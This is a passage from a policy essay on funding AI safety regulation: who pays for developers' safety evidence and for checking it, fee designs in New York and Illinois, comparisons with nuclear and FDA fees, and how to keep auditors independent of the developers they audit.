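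Few models would save anything like 1,000 extra lives a year, and a dangerous model could do harm for more than a year. But the sum shows that even a fairly accurate review could cause more deaths than it prevents if it is slow. Officials can reverse a wrongful refusal, but they can't undo a pandemic or bring back a patient who died waiting, so the comparison has to include the number of deaths on each side.

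Much of the delay is avoidable. Heron finished training in March and wasn't due for release until July, so officials could have started reading its file in the spring. A developer could also release a model in stages. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring developers to demonstrate safety could encourage staged releases. Heron's developer might first prove that the model was safe for vetted hospital staff, who could use it while officials considered the evidence for a public release.

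Officials should also consider what customers will use instead, as the Fifth Circuit told EPA to do with asbestos. Attacks succeed 4% of the time against Heron and 20% of the time against Elder's model. If officials hold back Heron while Elder's model stays on sale, some of Heron's customers may switch to Elder's model, and the public could end up less safe. A permit rule should therefore cover existing models with the same dangerous capability and give their developers a short deadline to make the case that they are safe.

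## Who pays for the proof, developers or taxpayers?

A law can require Heron's developer to prove that the model is safe while taxpayers pay the officials who check the proof. Someone has to pay for producing the evidence, for checking it, and for any harm that results if it is wrong.

| Duty | Producing the evidence | Checking it | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Developer | Taxpayers, unless the law charges fees | Victims, except for what they can recover from the developer |
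| Audit | Developer | Developer pays the auditor; taxpayers or fees pay the officials who read the report | Victims, who may be unable to sue the auditor |
| Permit | Developer, which usually needs more evidence | Taxpayers or applicants' fees | Victims, with a weaker claim if the law treats the permit as a defence |

Developers pay for the evidence in every case, so most of the argument is about who pays for checking it.

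### What the evidence costs

The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, under which reporting would have taken each company about 330 hours a year. That is $66,000 at $200 an hour, a guess at the average rate for lawyers and engineers. The department assumed that companies would answer questions about work they were already doing, not run new tests.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that if a "high-risk" system, such as recruitment software, cost about €170,000 to build, complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these make up between 5% and 9% of the system's cost. The percentages don't apply to a frontier model, because its developer would spend far more on safety tests but its training costs would be higher by an even larger factor.

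Neither figure covers a full safety case for a permit, which can be expensive. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for US design approval.

Some of the evidence on Heron would be much cheaper. If each of 2,000 attacks on its safeguards took an expert half an hour, the test would cost $200,000 at the same hourly rate. A laboratory trial with volunteers would cost more. Nobody can give a sensible estimate for loss of control, because nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. The cost therefore depends mostly on how much proof the law requires, and for which dangers.

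### What regulators can spend on checking

CAISI, the US body that evaluates AI models, has a small budget. Congress allowed it "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Its parent agency, NIST, wants to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%.

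British taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which has put its funding at about £66 million a year, or very roughly $88 million. That is eight times CAISI's current budget.

Placing six inspectors at each of six companies would cost $14.4 million a year if each inspector cost $400,000, including equipment and overheads. That is more than CAISI now spends on everything. The estimate may be too low, given what AI companies pay. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000.

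The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, addressed both problems. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts above the federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the verifiers it licensed. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, and Congress often provides less. The draft wouldn't create a permit system, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out, so the money would go on standards, evaluations and supervising verifiers.

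The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that part of the draft, contains no such sum. Its new Under Secretary would have to write rules, license verifiers and review every incident report developers sent. But the text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary charge developers only for running the register. Taxpayers would pay for everything else, if Congress provided the money.

A separate bill by Jay Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. A House panel advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Money for CAISI wouldn't automatically reach the Under Secretary, so Congress could pass both bills and still leave the main regulator short of staff.

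### Two states that charge developers

New York has gone furthest in charging the industry. The final version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, gives the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must pay pro rata shares of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until they have paid.

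Illinois ties a similar charge to its disclosure statement. The General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, which preceded the signed law, adds any deficit from earlier years to each developer's share, so the state recovers its costs even if it initially underestimates them. METR lists the pro rata fee among the signed law's requirements. California's SB 53 charges developers no fee, so the state pays for the Office of Emergency Services to read their filings.

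Neither New York's nor Illinois's fee clause specifies what developers' shares should be proportional to, and the choice matters a great deal. If five developers had to split equally the whole $100 million a year that the federal draft would authorise, each would pay $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. A company that spent $10 billion on AI over those years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "very large" developer, would pay the equivalent of 0.6% of that spending. A company that spent $1 billion, the threshold for a "large" developer, would pay 6%.

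| Developer | AI spending over three years | Equal shares | Shares by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four very large developers | $10 billion | $60 million (0.6%) | $73 million (0.73%) |
| One smaller developer | $1 billion | $60 million (6%) | $7.3 million (0.73%) |

Shares in proportion to spending are clearly fairer here, and they hardly change what the big companies pay.

Profit would be a worse measure. The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest online platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta complained that companies making a loss paid nothing, leaving others to cover the cost of supervising them. A similar fee could exempt an AI developer that loses billions of dollars a year while training a very dangerous model. Meta and TikTok also won a court case in 2025 because the Commission had set out its fee calculation method in the wrong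 kind of legal act. It would be safer for legislators to put the formula in the statute. The AI Act has no such fee, and the EU budget pays for the AI Office.

### How reactors and medicines pay for their regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress exempts. In fiscal 2025, fees covered roughly $800 million of its budget of about $940 million. Companies pay a little over $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, and a little over $300 an hour for the time staff spend on their applications. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. That rate came to less than half the normal one, so taxpayers now cover some of the cost of those reviews.

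Hourly billing gives the NRC little reason to hurry, and applicants have long complained about paying for slow reviews. But it also makes applicants pay for the extra scrutiny that complicated applications need. Congress sets the agency's budget, so a reactor owner can't cut the NRC's funding by refusing to pay.

The FDA charges a fixed fee instead. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a new drug with clinical data, and about $440,000 a year for each approved prescription product. A small company can get the fee waived on its first application. The applicant pays whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug.

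Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. A 2002 GAO report found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, but the extra reviewers very probably helped.

There is also some evidence that safety suffered. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after, but a difference that small could easily be chance. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found a clearer pattern. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety withdrawals and serious warnings than those approved at other times.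 FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012.

That evidence counts against rushed decisions more than against fees. Faster decisions also had large benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

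The bigger threat to the FDA's independence is how Congress renews the fees. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Fees pay for well over half of its work on human drugs, so it can't easily walk away from those talks. An AI regulator with only five companies to charge would be even more exposed to industry pressure. A permanent fee law, with the amount set by Congress or a fixed formula, would give the companies less to bargain over.

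An AI regulator should probably rely more on a yearly levy than on a fee for each application. If Heron's developer had to pay $5 million per release, it would have a reason to describe its next model as an update. Inspectors also have work to do between releases, since some of the worst dangers arise from internal use.

### Will customers and small firms end up paying?

Developers will pass on some of the cost to customers. A company at the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for very large developers, $5 billion over three years, averages about $1.7 billion a year in revenue. A $20 million fee would be 1.2% of that, and would add 24 cents to a $20 monthly subscription if the company passed on all of it. It seems reasonable for the people who use a model to pay for checking it, rather than taxpayers who may never use it.

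The complaint about small firms is more serious, but exempting companies below a threshold addresses much of it. New York's charge applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and ARI's blueprint would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. A university laboratory or an ordinary start-up would pay nothing under either. A company that has just crossed a threshold does face a sudden charge, which is another reason to scale the fee to spending.

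Scaling the fee doesn't help with fixed costs, though. Suppose a yearly audit costs $2 million regardless of company size. Over three years, the $6 million total is 0.06% of spending for the $10 billion developer and 0.6% for the $1 billion one. The smaller company may also have fewer people available to answer the auditor's questions. A regulator could remove most of this difference by paying the auditors from a common fund and charging developers in proportion to their spending.

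### Paying the auditor without buying the verdict

A common fund would also reduce auditors' conflict of interest. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid a developer to tie its yearly auditor's pay to the findings. This rules out the most direct kind of bribe, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that writes a harsh report may never get another contract.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned each of those factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of the readings checked. In the second year it also paid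 auditors for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many factories as just inside the legal limit when their emissions were above it. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

This is the best evidence for not letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far easier than judging a safety case, because a second team can repeat the reading, whereas two honest experts could disagree about Heron. But an auditor who relies more on judgment can more easily favor a client, so the argument for independence is, if anything, stronger for AI.

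ARI proposes a similar arrangement. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government examiners would have to rotate, and the law would restrict moves between either job and the companies. ARI would set the revenue cap according to the size of the market, which is sensible because a strict cap can't work in an industry this small. A verifier that only audited five developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its revenue from each.

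ARI would have government examiners do all the work until enough accredited firms existed. Each developer would then choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would also examine the company. In the last phase, a second verifier chosen by the government would take over most of the government's examination work. If two examinations reached markedly different results, the regulator would investigate. The Gujarat result suggests that the government should assign verifiers as soon as any are accredited, instead of waiting for the last phase.

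The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to point out problems. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and revoking a licence has no effect on a firm that has already closed after a disaster. ARI would allow such protection only while government examiners were doing the same work, and would reduce it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers.

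### Who pays if everyone was wrong?

US nuclear law makes the whole industry share the cost of an accident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to a limit, raising the total available to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle claims above that amount, so taxpayers may have to pay the rest.

A pool like this could work for AI accidents of moderate size, such as a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage. It would also give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards. But it would cover very little of the loss in the worst cases. At $13 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, and the nuclear pool would cover about 0.1% of that. The victims would bear nearly all the loss, whatever the law had required the developer to file or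 prove.

That makes spending on checks look cheap. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such a pandemic amounted to an expected loss of $13 billion a year. A regulator with a budget of $100 million a year would more than pay for itself if it reduced that chance by 1%, because it would prevent an expected loss of $130 million a year. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the true risk could be far lower. If it were one in 100,000, the regulator would have to eliminate about three-quarters of the risk to break even on pandemics alone.
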